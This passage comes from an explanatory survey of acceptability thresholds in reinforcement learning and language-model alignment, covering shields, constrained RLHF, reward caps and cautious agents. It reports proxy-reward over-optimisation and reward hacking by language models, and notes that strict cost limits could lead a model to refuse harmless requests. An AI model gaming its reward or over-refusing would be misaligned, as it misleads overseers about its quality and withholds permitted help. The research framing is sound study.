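RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield in all four environments. Each method exceeded the permitted risk once, by no more than the reported spread of the results. ProbShield divides the permitted risk among the possible next states. In theory this preserves the best policy for the total limit, but it complicates the learner's choices and makes training less effective.

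In a wider set of small environments, RECREG stayed within the limit in almost all cases and exceeded it mainly in the larger ones. These figures come from the last 100 training episodes, so they don't show how many violations happened earlier. For Seaquest, Goodall and Belardinelli used a neural network to simulate possible futures. RECREG scored higher than the other methods and had a low violation rate. For one of the two rules they tested, an agent with no safety mechanism also had a low violation rate, because obeying that rule is close to playing well.

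### Blocking too much or too little

If the shield overestimates an action's risk, the agent loses a useful option and may never discover the error, because it gets no data on actions it doesn't take. If the shield underestimates the risk, the agent may take a dangerous action. Training can make underestimates more likely to matter. RECREG assigns a value of zero to rejected actions so that the learner stops proposing them, but the learner keeps proposing dangerous, high-reward actions whose risk the shield underestimates.

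The counting version of RECREG accounts for errors in its risk estimates by subtracting a margin from the budget. With a budget of 0.1% and a margin of 0.04%, it approves only actions with an estimated risk of at most 0.06%. If the model is so inaccurate that the margin exceeds the budget, the shield cannot approve any action and the backup policy chooses every action.

Giving every step an equal risk budget can lose reward unnecessarily, even when the risk estimates are perfect. Suppose only one of the robot's 20 decisions is risky, with a 1% chance of a violation. The shield blocks it because the budget for that step is 0.1%, although the robot could take the risk and stay within the daily total of 2%. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest starting with the whole total and subtracting, after each step, only the probability of a violation at that step. Subtracting future risk as well would count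 it again at later steps.

The shield's estimate also depends on which policy it assumes will choose the later actions. Recovery RL, a 2021 method with a similar design, estimates the risk of continuing with the learner and the backup policy combined. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that this can block actions unnecessarily. For example, the robot might be able to enter a street safely if it then slows down, but an estimate that assumes it will speed up again would rule out the street.

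### No violations during learning

Some researchers require that the agent never violate its limit during learning, but apply the limit to whole policies instead of single actions. Every policy the agent tries must have an acceptable expected cost, even though the agent is still learning what its actions do.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026), the agent generates many plausible models of the environment and refines them as data comes in. Before each episode, it considers policies whose expected cost stays below the limit, with some margin, in every model, and looks for the one with the highest expected reward. Suppose a policy's collision risk is 0.8% in one model, 1.5% in another and 2.6% in a third. If the limit is 2%, the policy fails because of the third model, even though its average risk is about 1.6%. With enough models, at least one is very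 likely to be close to the real environment, so a policy that passes in all of them is very likely to be safe.

The agent also has to choose policies that teach it enough about the environment. It stops exploring when no safe policy would do so.

The proof assumes that the designer knows how wrong the initial model can be, and that at least one policy is safe in every environment within that range. Even then, the agent is guaranteed to match only the policies it can reach by gradual changes that stay safe throughout. For instance, a robot might be safe if it waits for a tram or crosses quickly ahead of it, but not if it crosses at a medium speed. A robot that starts by waiting may therefore never discover that it could cross quickly.

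Vignola and colleagues' agent stayed within its limit throughout training in simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, but a version that checked only the average model did not. After initial training on recorded drives, a real remote-controlled race car using the method also stayed within its limit while learning to drive around tyres. The car used neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. Vignola and colleagues leave limits on individual states to future work.

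*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents with several goals, such as efficiency and low energy use. The agent starts out knowing one safe policy and its cost. Before each episode, it makes a deliberately high estimate of a new policy's cost, then chooses at random between the new policy and the safe one, with probabilities that keep the expected cost within the limit.

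Suppose the risk limit is 2%, the safe policy is route A with a 0.2% risk, and the new policy has an estimated risk of 5%. The robot must choose route A with probability at least (5 − 2)/(5 − 0.2), or 62.5%. If it has no data yet and has to assume a 100% risk, it can try the new policy on only about one day in 55.

"Zero violation" in this sense refers to the risk calculated before the random choice. On a day when the robot uses the new policy, its risk may be 5%, or even 100% at the beginning. Li and colleagues also have a version with a limit for each step, but it too limits only the average cost at that step. A shield with a threshold of 0.1% would reject such risks whenever it could estimate them correctly.

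If the agent knows a safe policy but not its cost, it can measure the cost by repeating that policy, still without violations. For the robot, whose safe policy is 1.8 percentage points below the limit, the bound on the measuring time is about 450,000 days at 95% confidence in a training run of a million days. If the agent doesn't know a safe policy, it has to look for one and may violate the limit while searching. Li and colleagues prove that the total violation then stays below a constant, however long training continues.

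The closer the safe policy is to the limit, the less the agent can explore. In the bound on lost performance, halving the distance between the safe policy and the limit means the agent needs about sixteen times as many episodes to get the same result. Li and colleagues report no experiments, so the slowdown in practice is unknown. Staying in the depot would keep the robot as far from the limit as possible, but the robot would deliver nothing on days when it chose that policy.

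## How are acceptability thresholds used in training language models?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, the programs behind chatbots. The state is the user's prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. Thresholds can limit one quality of the answers, such as harmfulness, while training maximises another, such as helpfulness. They can also cap the reward, because a reward learned from human judgements is a proxy that training can over-optimise.

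### How a reward model steers training

Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers learn one from people's judgements, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train the model to imitate good example answers. Next they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict the choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r. If one answer scores 2 points more than another, people should prefer it about 88% of the time. Finally, the language model writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model maximises

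E[r] − β × KL

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one produced by the imitation stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty for this movement. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the penalty preserves language quality and helps prevent over-optimisation.

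### Helpfulness within a limit on harm

A single score has to merge qualities that can conflict. Instructions for making a poison may be very helpful to the person who asks for them. *Safe RLHF* (2023), on which many later methods build, keeps helpfulness and harm apart. People compare the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model r, the harmfulness comparisons train a cost model c, and the language model then has to

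maximise E[r] − β × KL subject to E[c] ≤ τ

where τ is the acceptability threshold. This is the delivery robot's problem with harmful answers in place of collisions, and training adjusts a Lagrange multiplier λ in the same way. To estimate E[c], Safe RLHF keeps a moving average of the cost model's recent outputs. It also divides the combined score by 1 + λ:

(r − λc) / (1 + λ)

When λ is 3, helpfulness gets a quarter of the weight and harm gets three quarters. The weights always add up to 1, so a rising λ shifts the balance toward reducing harm without making the training updates ever larger.

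*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that the method needs a lot of memory and computation, because developers have to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model. Training can also cycle around the limit, as it did for the delivery robot, and meet the limit only on average. Developers deploy the last model that training produces, which may violate the limit, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes that they cannot simply average the parameters of a large model.

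Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use a simple example to show that such updates can move away from the solution. In its simplest version, one player adjusts x to raise the product xy while another adjusts y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0, but if both move at once with a step size of 0.1, every update takes them about 0.5% further away from it. Their method predicts the next step of both the model and λ, and uses the prediction to correct the actual update. They prove that the last model then converges to the solution if training can set the probability of every answer freely, but for a real neural network they prove only that it gets close.

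*Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead uses a fixed penalty P on any excess over the limit:

E[r] − P × max(E[c] − τ, 0)

For the robot with a 2% collision limit, any penalty P above 85 parcels per collision makes the best permitted mixture of routes B and C the best plan overall. The designer can therefore choose a high enough penalty without knowing the exact cutoff. If P is too low, the robot goes over the limit and stays over it.

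### Applying the threshold while the model writes

Retraining a model for every new limit is expensive, and what counts as acceptable varies between users and tasks. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) therefore leaves the language model unchanged and applies thresholds while it writes. The paper takes its idea from Simon: the model should maximise one quality, while the others only have to be good enough. Its method, SITAlign, chooses each token in four steps:

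1. The language model proposes ten possible next tokens.
2. For each token, SITAlign estimates an action value for every quality. It lets an existing model finish the answer and scores the result with the reward model for that quality.
3. It calculates a multiplier λ for each quality that has a threshold. An exact calculation would take too long, so SITAlign uses an approximate formula.
4. It multiplies each token's original probability by exp((Q₁ + λQ₂)/β) and picks the next token using the new probabilities.

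Q₁ is the action value for the quality to maximise, and Q₂ is the action value for a quality with a threshold.

Suppose two tokens are equally likely at first. One leads to answers that average 2 for helpfulness and −16 for harmlessness, and the other to answers that average 1 and −8. The harmlessness threshold is −12 and β is 1. With λ at 0, the model picks the more helpful token 73% of the time, and harmlessness averages about −13.8. With λ at 0.125, it picks each token half the time, and the average is exactly −12. The threshold applies to the average over possible next tokens, so the model can meet it while still picking the more harmful token half the time.

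The paper tested SITAlign on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts and answers with safety judgements. It compared SITAlign with MOD, a method that maximises a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness. The language model GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. A method's win-tie rate is the percentage of prompts on which its answer scored at least as high as the baseline model's. SITAlign met the harmlessness threshold, and its win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's. MOD had a higher win-tie rate for harmlessness, which is unsurprising because it has no threshold at which it stops optimising harmlessness.

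The harmlessness standard in this test was lenient. The paper set it at a win-tie rate of 50%, so SITAlign could meet it even if GPT-4 rated its answers less harmless than the baseline's on half the prompts. No people judged the answers, and GPT-4 had also helped to choose the threshold. The paper's theoretical guarantee limits the error in the Lagrangian, which adds helpfulness and penalties together, so it does not directly limit how far an answer may fall below the threshold.

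### Finding the multiplier in advance

Chittepu and colleagues also leave the language model unchanged, but they calculate λ once, before anyone uses the system. Their method, LARA, rates complete answers by r − λc. Raising λ can never increase the average cost of the policy that is best for this score, so a simple search can find the λ that just meets the limit:

1. The language model writes several answers to each of a small set of calibration prompts, and the reward and cost models score them.
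2. For a trial value of λ, LARA gives each answer a weight of exp((r − λc)/β) relative to the other answers to the same prompt, and calculates the average cost with these weights.
3. If the average is above the limit, LARA raises λ. If it is below, LARA lowers λ. Each trial halves the range that remains to be searched.

Suppose a prompt has two equally common answers, one with a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, and the other with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The limit on average cost is 0, and β is 1. At λ = 0, the more harmful answer gets 88% of the weight, and the average cost is 0.76. At λ = 1, the answers get equal weight, and the average cost is 0. At λ = 2, the more harmful answer gets 12%, and the average cost is −0.76. Raising λ above 1 therefore reduces helpfulness more than the limit requires.

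The simplest way to use the result is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc. Chittepu and colleagues treat the calibrated λ as exact for best-of-N sampling, although always returning the top answer differs from drawing answers with the weights used in the calibration. The match therefore needs testing, and it held in their experiments, where smaller values of λ broke the limit and larger ones met it with less helpful answers. For methods that steer each token, they claim only that the calibrated λ is a sensible guess.

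LARA was tested on two language models of about three billion parameters, small by current standards. When scored by separate reward and cost models, best-of-N with the calibrated λ gave the best compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness of all the methods that leave the language model unchanged. It was also more helpful than SafeDPO, which retrains the model, and close to it on harmlessness. Safe RLHF had the best compromise overall. On this evidence, LARA suits developers who can't afford retraining or whose limits change often.

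The evidence for LARA depends on which model judges the answers. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same methods, it also ranked Safe RLHF first, but its ratings of the best-of-N answers hardly changed with λ. Even answers chosen with no penalty for harm, which the cost model scored as very harmful, got about the same ratings. Chittepu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models, and concluded that it tends to merge the two into a general impression of quality. That is plausible, but LARA's effect still appeared only in scores from models of the same kind as those it optimises. The SITAlign result is also harder to interpret, since GPT-4 might merge the two qualities in the same way.

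Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the calibrated λ may be too low if users ask more dangerous questions than the calibration prompts contain. They suggest repeating the calibration on random resamples of the prompts and using one of the higher resulting values of λ, but they have no proof that this works.

### A minimum for helpfulness

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) maximises one learned reward while keeping the average of another above a minimum. The rewards can come from two groups of people, so that a system serves its main users as well as possible while meeting a set standard for a protected group. They can also measure two qualities, as in the paper's experiment, which maximised safety subject to a minimum for helpfulness. The method is "offline" because it learns only from a fixed set of human comparisons.

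The experiment used about 74,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF for training and 7,000 for testing. For each prompt, the policy only set the probabilities of two existing answers. The helpfulness threshold was −0.6473, which is 70% of the way from the reference policy's average to the highest average available in the training data.

| Learned score | Reference policy | Trained policy | Trained policy on test prompts |
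|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −1.8997 | −1.6034 | −1.6044 |
| Helpfulness | −0.8867 | −0.6479 | −0.6287 |
| Shortfall below the helpfulness threshold | 0.2394 | 0.0006 | 0.0000 |

Training almost eliminated the shortfall and improved safety. But the same learned scores guided the training and measured the result, so the experiment shows that the optimisation works, but not whether people would find the answers helpful enough. A model that writes its own answers also has far more than two to choose from.

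Latham and Moharrami account for errors in the learned scores by raising the threshold. If the helpfulness score could be wrong by up to 0.1, a policy whose average score is at least 0.1 above the minimum also has a true average that meets the minimum. If their algorithm cannot find a policy that meets the stricter threshold, it reports this and stops. The proof assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, which isn't necessarily true for a neural network trained from scratch.

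Comparisons between answers do not determine where zero is on a reward scale. If a reward model gives every answer to a particular prompt 5 extra points, its predictions about which answer people prefer stay the same, because only differences between scores matter, but answers that previously missed a threshold might now clear it. A threshold therefore needs a reward scale with a fixed zero. Training could instead require a minimum improvement over the reference model, which the extra points would not affect. This is a different standard, because a model can improve a lot on a poor reference and still be unacceptable.

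### Stopping at a proxy point

A limit on harm does not prevent over-optimisation of the helpfulness reward. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), even a nearly perfectly trained reward model is at best correlated with how well a chatbot serves its users. Measuring over-optimisation directly would require people to judge answers throughout training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this in a 2023 study by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people and training a smaller proxy model to imitate it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the typical result: both scores rise for a while, then the gold score often begins to fall while the proxy score keeps rising. Larger proxy models and more training data reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

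Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023 that training should keep the proxy reward from rising past its value at the turning point, which they called the proxy point. If the gold score peaks when the proxy reward averages 4, the proxy point is 4, even if further training could raise the proxy reward to 10. A designer finds the proxy point by experiment, for example by training once without a ceiling, regularly checking the answers against a trusted measure, and noting the proxy reward at which that measure peaks. If training uses several reward models, each has its own proxy point.

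A new training run then treats the proxy point as a limit:

maximise E[r] − β × KL subject to E[r] ≤ 4

The reward appears in both the objective and the constraint, so the Lagrangian gives it a weight of 1 − λ. While the average reward is below 4, λ falls to zero and the reward has its full weight. Once the average exceeds 4, λ grows and the weight shrinks. If λ passes 1, the weight turns negative and training starts to push the reward down. The multiplier therefore restrains the reward while the model keeps learning, whereas stopping the run at a chosen moment would end all learning.

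Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) re-tested the method in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, using a gold model with eight billion parameters and three proxy models with between 774 million and 2.7 billion. The ceiling kept the proxy reward close to the chosen point, but the gold reward kept changing. Training was also unstable, a common problem with Lagrange multipliers. Dai and colleagues concluded that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to tell when over-optimisation begins.

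The proxy point does not determine the gold reward, because very different answers can have the same proxy reward. A model held at an average of 4 can gradually replace good answers that score 4 with bad ones that also score 4. Dai and colleagues found that this danger grows as training continues, because the model writes more answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. The proxy agreed with the gold model in about 76% of comparisons involving familiar kinds of answer but only 58% of those involving unfamiliar kinds, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

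Their own method sets no ceiling on the reward. Instead, it assigns the lowest possible value to any token that would be unexpected at that point in an answer, given the proxy's training data. In their tests, the proxy and gold rewards both kept rising, and the final gold reward was higher than with any competing method. The result needs independent confirmation with human judges, because the researchers were evaluating their own method and the gold standard was a model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends human checks for any system trained this way, because a high reward-model score is not enough.

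### Capping the reward of each answer

A ceiling on the average reward still lets individual answers score far above it. Capping each answer's reward prevents this by replacing the reward r with min(r, B), where B is the cap. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that capping reduces reward hacking but also removes the difference in reward between the best answers and merely acceptable ones. With a cap of 2, for example, an answer worth 4 earns the same reward as one worth 2.

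The comparison of different rewards used two methods that steer an unchanged language model as it writes, ARGS and controlled decoding. Without steering, the model had an average reward of 2.95 on prompts from a collection of online discussions.

| Reward used for steering | ARGS | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Capped reward | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Soft threshold for each prompt | 3.40 | 3.37 |

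Capping made little difference with ARGS, but with controlled decoding it wiped out nearly all the benefit of steering.

The alternative is a soft threshold, which addresses a side effect of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty can preserve that model's biases. For example, suppose the reference model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If these values serve as rewards and β, the weight on the penalty, is 1, the neutral answer's share rises only to 23%. With rewards of 0 and 3, it rises to 69%, and the user is better off even though these rewards exaggerate the user's preference.

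Wang and colleagues proved that, if rewards must lie between 0 and B, the best scheme gives B to every answer above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The right threshold equals the average value of the answers that the model gives once it is steered by that scheme. Suppose a model is equally likely to give answers worth 1, 2 and 4, and the full reward B makes an answer nine times as likely relative to the others. If only the best answer earns B, the average value is

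(1 + 2 + 9 × 4) / 11 ≈ 3.5

A threshold of 3.5 is right because it gives B only to the best answer. The threshold would be lower for a prompt to which the model has only weaker answers. In practice, Wang and colleagues estimate the threshold from ten sample answers per prompt.

This sharp threshold also gives many different answers the same reward, and a tiny change in an answer's score can move its reward from 0 to B. Wang and colleagues therefore smooth the step:

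reward = B / (1 + e^(−α(r − m)))

Here m is the prompt's threshold and α sets how steep the step is. The reward still levels off near B, but a better answer always gets at least slightly more.

Wang and colleagues' comparison with capping is less decisive than it looks because they measured success by the original reward, the proxy whose high values a cap is supposed to ignore. GPT-4 also rated answers steered by the soft threshold at least as good as those steered by the original reward in about 67% of comparisons, but this test did not include capping. Capping wastes information if the reward model can reliably tell an answer worth 4 from one worth 2, but it is appropriate if scores above 2 mostly come from flaws in the reward model. Wang and colleagues tested their scheme only during text generation and left its use in training to future work.

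### Averages that hide unacceptable answers

Safe RLHF, LARA and the offline method of Latham and Moharrami all apply their thresholds to an average over prompts. Suppose a model's answers to nine ordinary questions each have a cost of −1, and its answer to a tenth, about mixing medicines, has a cost of 8. The average cost is −0.1, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though the tenth answer could injure someone. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this offsetting "safety compensation". Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee doesn't cover individual prompts or answers.

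LARA can accept a cost above the limit in exchange for a higher reward within a single prompt. For one of its test models, the calibrated λ, which is the weight on cost, was 0.6. An answer with a reward of 5 and a cost of 2 then scores 3.8, while one with a reward of 2 and a cost of −1 scores 2.6. With a cost limit of 0, best-of-N returns the first answer even though only the second meets the limit.

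Researchers settled for averages because the stricter condition is hard to train. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* explains that it would require the cost of every possible response to stay within the limit. Rectified Policy Optimization, the 2024 method, found a way to write this condition as an average after all. It counts any cost below zero as zero:

E[max(c, 0)] ≤ 0

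The nine harmless answers now contribute nothing, so the average cost in the example is 0.8, which breaks the limit. The left side can be zero only if the model never gives an answer with a positive cost, so safe answers can't offset dangerous ones. In the paper's experiments, training with an ordinary average limit, as in Safe RLHF, produced less safe models than this method did.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a similar formula with the opposite effect. It takes the average first and then replaces a negative result with zero. In the example, max(−0.1, 0) is 0, so there is no penalty. The paper's stated reason for using the average is that a limit on every answer would make training depend on the worst violation and become brittle.

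That worry has some basis. A language model gives almost every possible text at least a tiny probability, so E[max(c, 0)] may get very close to zero without reaching it. A standard multiplier for this limit can then only rise, as it did for the delivery robot with an unreachable collision limit. Errors in the cost model also cause more trouble under the stricter rule. Suppose an answer's true cost is −0.5, and the cost model's estimate is 1 too high half the time and 1 too low the other half. These errors cancel out in an ordinary average, but the stricter rule counts the estimates of 0.5 in full and those of −1.5 as zero, so an acceptable answer appears to break the limit by 0.25 on average. To comply, the model would have to stay well below the limit on every prompt, perhaps by refusing harmless requests.

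Later methods include SITAlign, which sets its threshold separately for each prompt and each partly written answer, but averages over possible continuations and only approximates λ. Chittepu and colleagues also mention two methods from their own earlier work. HC-RLHF adds a statistical guarantee, and a 2026 method constrains the whole distribution of costs, since controlling only the average can miss rare but severe failures.

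## Do thresholds make agents more cautious and more predictable?

The delivery robot is cautious only while its threshold is low. An agent that only has to meet a modest standard has less reason to take chances than one that maximises its reward. If the robot maximises its chance of delivering at least 5 parcels, it takes route A, which always delivers 6. If the operator raises the threshold to 11, routes A and B can never reach it, so the robot takes C, which delivers 12 parcels on 80% of days and has the highest collision risk of the three.

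### Within reach and out of reach

An agent that maximises its chance of meeting a threshold avoids risk if it can meet the threshold safely, and gambles if it can't. A narrow miss counts the same as a wide one, so it loses nothing by trying a long shot. Similarly, people tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble, but a gamble to a sure loss, according to research by Kahneman and Tversky cited in *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

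The same agent can be cautious or gamble, depending on how far it is from its threshold. Suppose a delivery robot's threshold is 5 parcels a day and it has one stop left. It can either deliver one parcel for certain or take an even chance of delivering three or none. If it has delivered four, it takes the certain parcel. If it has delivered three, one more would not reach the threshold, so it gambles. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) makes the general point that whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on the reward collected so far. The paper proves that a reward function that depends only on the current step cannot express any of the standard risk-averse utility functions.

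Other forms of threshold don't encourage gambling. An agent that maximises its capped return never prefers a gamble to a sure return equal to the gamble's average. An agent with only a floor under its expected return doesn't care how risky an option is, as long as the option's average return meets the floor.

A designer can also count an accident as a failure. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) shows how to compute the policy most likely to reach a target without first leaving a safe region. For example, an investor may want to reach a certain level of wealth without first falling below a minimum. Counting accidents as failures helps if there is a safer way to reach the target, but with a threshold of 11 parcels there isn't one. If collisions are independent of the number of deliveries, route C's chance of success falls from 80% to 76%, and the agent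 still chooses it because the other routes have no chance of success.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) trained agents to maximise the average of only their best outcomes, which has much the same effect as setting a very high threshold. The agents were tested on a small grid where riskier paths offered a higher best return but a lower average. They took the greatest risks when only the best tenth of outcomes or less counted, which gave them about a one-in-eight chance of the highest possible return. They took fewer risks as that fraction grew. Even the most risk-seeking agents rarely ended up with nothing, because they adapted to how their gambles turned out, which a robot can't do after a collision.

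### A fixed reward for asking

An agent in an unfamiliar situation may not know whether it can meet the threshold, and it can be dangerously wrong about this. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem with an agent that labels pictures of handwritten digits. The agent earns 1 for a correct label and nothing for a wrong one. An eleventh action, which can be thought of as asking for help, always earns 0.25. This sets a minimum standard for guessing, since a guess is worth more than asking only if it has more than a 25% chance of being right.

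After training on digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing, which none of the ten labels fit. Its eleventh action, asking for help, would be sensible here, but an agent that relied on a single neural network to predict rewards chose it less than 2% of the time. The agent extrapolated from the digits, and predicting a high reward for just one of the ten labels was enough to make it guess instead of asking for help.

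Mohammedalamen and colleagues therefore trained the agent to take its own uncertainty into account, using a method called k-of-N:

1. Train 2,000 networks to predict rewards from the digits, each with different initial weights and with the examples in a different order.
2. Draw N of the networks and work out how well the current policy does according to each one.
3. Keep the k networks that give the worst results, and adjust the policy to do better on those.
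4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other networks, 100 times in this experiment.

Suppose three networks predict that the label "3" will earn 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05 for a picture of a boot. All three predict 0.25 for asking for help, because that action has always earned 0.25. The predictions for "3" average 0.35, so an agent that chooses by the average guesses "3". An agent that chooses by the lowest prediction asks for help, because 0.05 is less than 0.25.

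The most cautious version, with k = 1 and N = 20, asked for help this often:

| How the worst network was chosen | Clothing | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| By its average over all the pictures | 29% | 6% |
| Separately for each picture | 89% | 68% |

The figures in the first row are lower because a network that gives a bad result for one picture may give a good one for another, and these results partly cancel out. When the worst network was chosen for each picture, the agent asked for help with clothing 46 times as often as the single-network agent. The letters it still labelled as digits included o, s and z, which resemble 0, 5 and 2.

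In a harder version, the labels were bets of different sizes. The label "0" earned 1 if correct and lost about 0.2 if wrong, while "9" earned 10 or lost about 1.2. Asking for help earned 0.05 if a signal showed that help was available, and otherwise lost about 1.2. When shown clothing, the cautious agents learned to ask often if help was available. If it wasn't, they never asked and placed smaller bets instead. But they also labelled fewer familiar digits correctly. When the worst network was chosen for each picture and help was available, the most cautious agent labelled 84% of the digits correctly, compared with 99% for an agent that used the average prediction.

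The fixed reward alone didn't make an agent cautious, since the single-network agent had the same option and hardly used it. The k-of-N method also needed enough data. When the networks were trained on only 1% of the digits, with some noise added to the rewards, they did not learn that asking always gave about the same reward, and the method no longer produced caution. It did with 10% of the digits.

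In a simulated driving task, k-of-N made agents cautious without a help action. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road. When they later appeared on the road, the more cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer of them, while the others almost always drove at full speed. The method assumes the agent knows how its actions change the environment, and it must evaluate every policy exactly, so it does not yet suit large problems. Mohammedalamen and colleagues published the work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

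### Caution without a threshold

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that is also cautious without a minimum reward. The agent trains in a range of environments where failure does no harm, then moves to an unfamiliar one, where it might have to drive a wider car than any it has driven. One version rates each plan by the worse half of its predicted outcomes, and another subtracts a penalty for predicted catastrophes from the plan's rating. In four simulated tasks, the agent earned more reward and had fewer catastrophic failures than the methods it was compared with. As it learns about the new environment, its predictions become more certain and it needs less caution.

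Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, proved guarantees for an idealised agent of this kind. The agent keeps the most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches β, say 95%. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected return across these models.

Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it has a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor, according to how probable it thinks they are, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of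 deferring falls towards zero.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Suppose the delivery robot has never driven onto a frozen canal. One possible model agrees with the true one about everything so far, but predicts that driving onto the ice will end all reward forever. As long as the robot stays off the ice, no observation can count against this model any more than against the true one. If the robot keeps it among the models it considers, the worst-case value of driving onto the ice is zero. The robot therefore does something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that it never causes such an event for the first time is at least

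1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true model, and c is how probable the model with the trap is compared with the true one. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that a period of practice led by the mentor can raise w, and so reduce the pessimism required.

The designer doesn't have to describe the disaster in advance or even be able to recognise it. But the proof applies equally to harmless new events, so the agent may also avoid useful discoveries. The mentor also has to be trustworthy, because the theorem doesn't cover what the mentor does. In its general form, the agent would take far too much computation to run. Still, it shows that a maximiser can be cautious without an acceptability threshold on reward, if it maximises a sufficiently pessimistic estimate.

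Later work makes more specific assumptions about the environment. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) concludes that if a class of policies can be learned when there is no risk of catastrophe, an agent that can ask for help can also learn it when there is a risk. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can learn safely and effectively when some errors are permanent, if it has a mentor and can apply what it learns to similar states.

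In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent that has no mentor and can only commit to an action or abstain. A mistake can cause unlimited losses. If the agent always commits at first in order to learn, its expected regret is infinite, so their agent abstains when a situation is too different from those it knows.

### When many policies pass

A threshold might also make an agent more predictable, if people can rely on it to do roughly what the standard requires and no more. Critics of satisficing object that a standard such as "at least 5 parcels a day on average" doesn't determine which qualifying policy the agent will follow. If the robot passes 20 junctions in a day and has three options at each, it has about 3.5 billion possible routes. Even if only 1% of them meet the threshold, about 35 million remain. The standard also allows the robot to deliver more than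 the minimum, or to spend its spare time doing anything that doesn't interfere with deliveries.

A maximiser usually has far fewer options than a satisficer. Someone who knows its goal can often work out what the best plan looks like without knowing how the agent searches for it. A satisficer's choice depends on the details of its program. For example, Michel's simple bandit algorithm, RS and SELECT can all meet the same threshold with different options.

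The objection is correct about the formula, but every working agent also has some rule for choosing among acceptable options, and a designer can specify that rule. Simon's rule was to take the first satisfactory option, which is predictable only if people know the agent's search order. If the robot checks its routes in alphabetical order, it will take A every day. A quantilizer breaks ties at random, so people can predict how often it will take each route but not which one it will take today.

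Another reply is to give the agent a default action. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to robots that generate several possible actions and carry out the one a checking program rates highest. If every candidate is unsafe, the highest-rated one is unsafe too, so the method lets the robot abstain. That covers cases where no action passes, but the objection is about cases where too many do. A default could answer the objection if the robot considered it first, keeping to its usual route as long as that route meets the standard and looking for another only when it doesn't. Its behaviour would then be easy to predict on most days. The default itself must be safe, and abstaining would not be safe for a car in the middle of a motorway.

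A second objective, such as minimising collisions, narrows the choice further. But the robot is then maximising a measure of safety, and it can over-optimise a poor one just as it could a poor measure of deliveries. Ties can also remain, as they did between two of the routes through the building in the side-effect experiments.

### Differences between training runs

Two agents trained on the same complete objective can still behave differently. Training begins with random weights and involves random exploration, so the same program can produce a good policy on one run and a bad one on the next. *Sat-EnQ* (Çiftçi, 2025) used a threshold to reduce this variation.

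The method addresses a known weakness of Q-learning, which estimates the value of an action from the highest estimated value in the next state. Suppose two actions are each worth 5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher of the two estimates averages 5.5, and the error spreads to earlier states. Sat-EnQ limits it by calculating

target = r + γ × min(highest next value, B + m)

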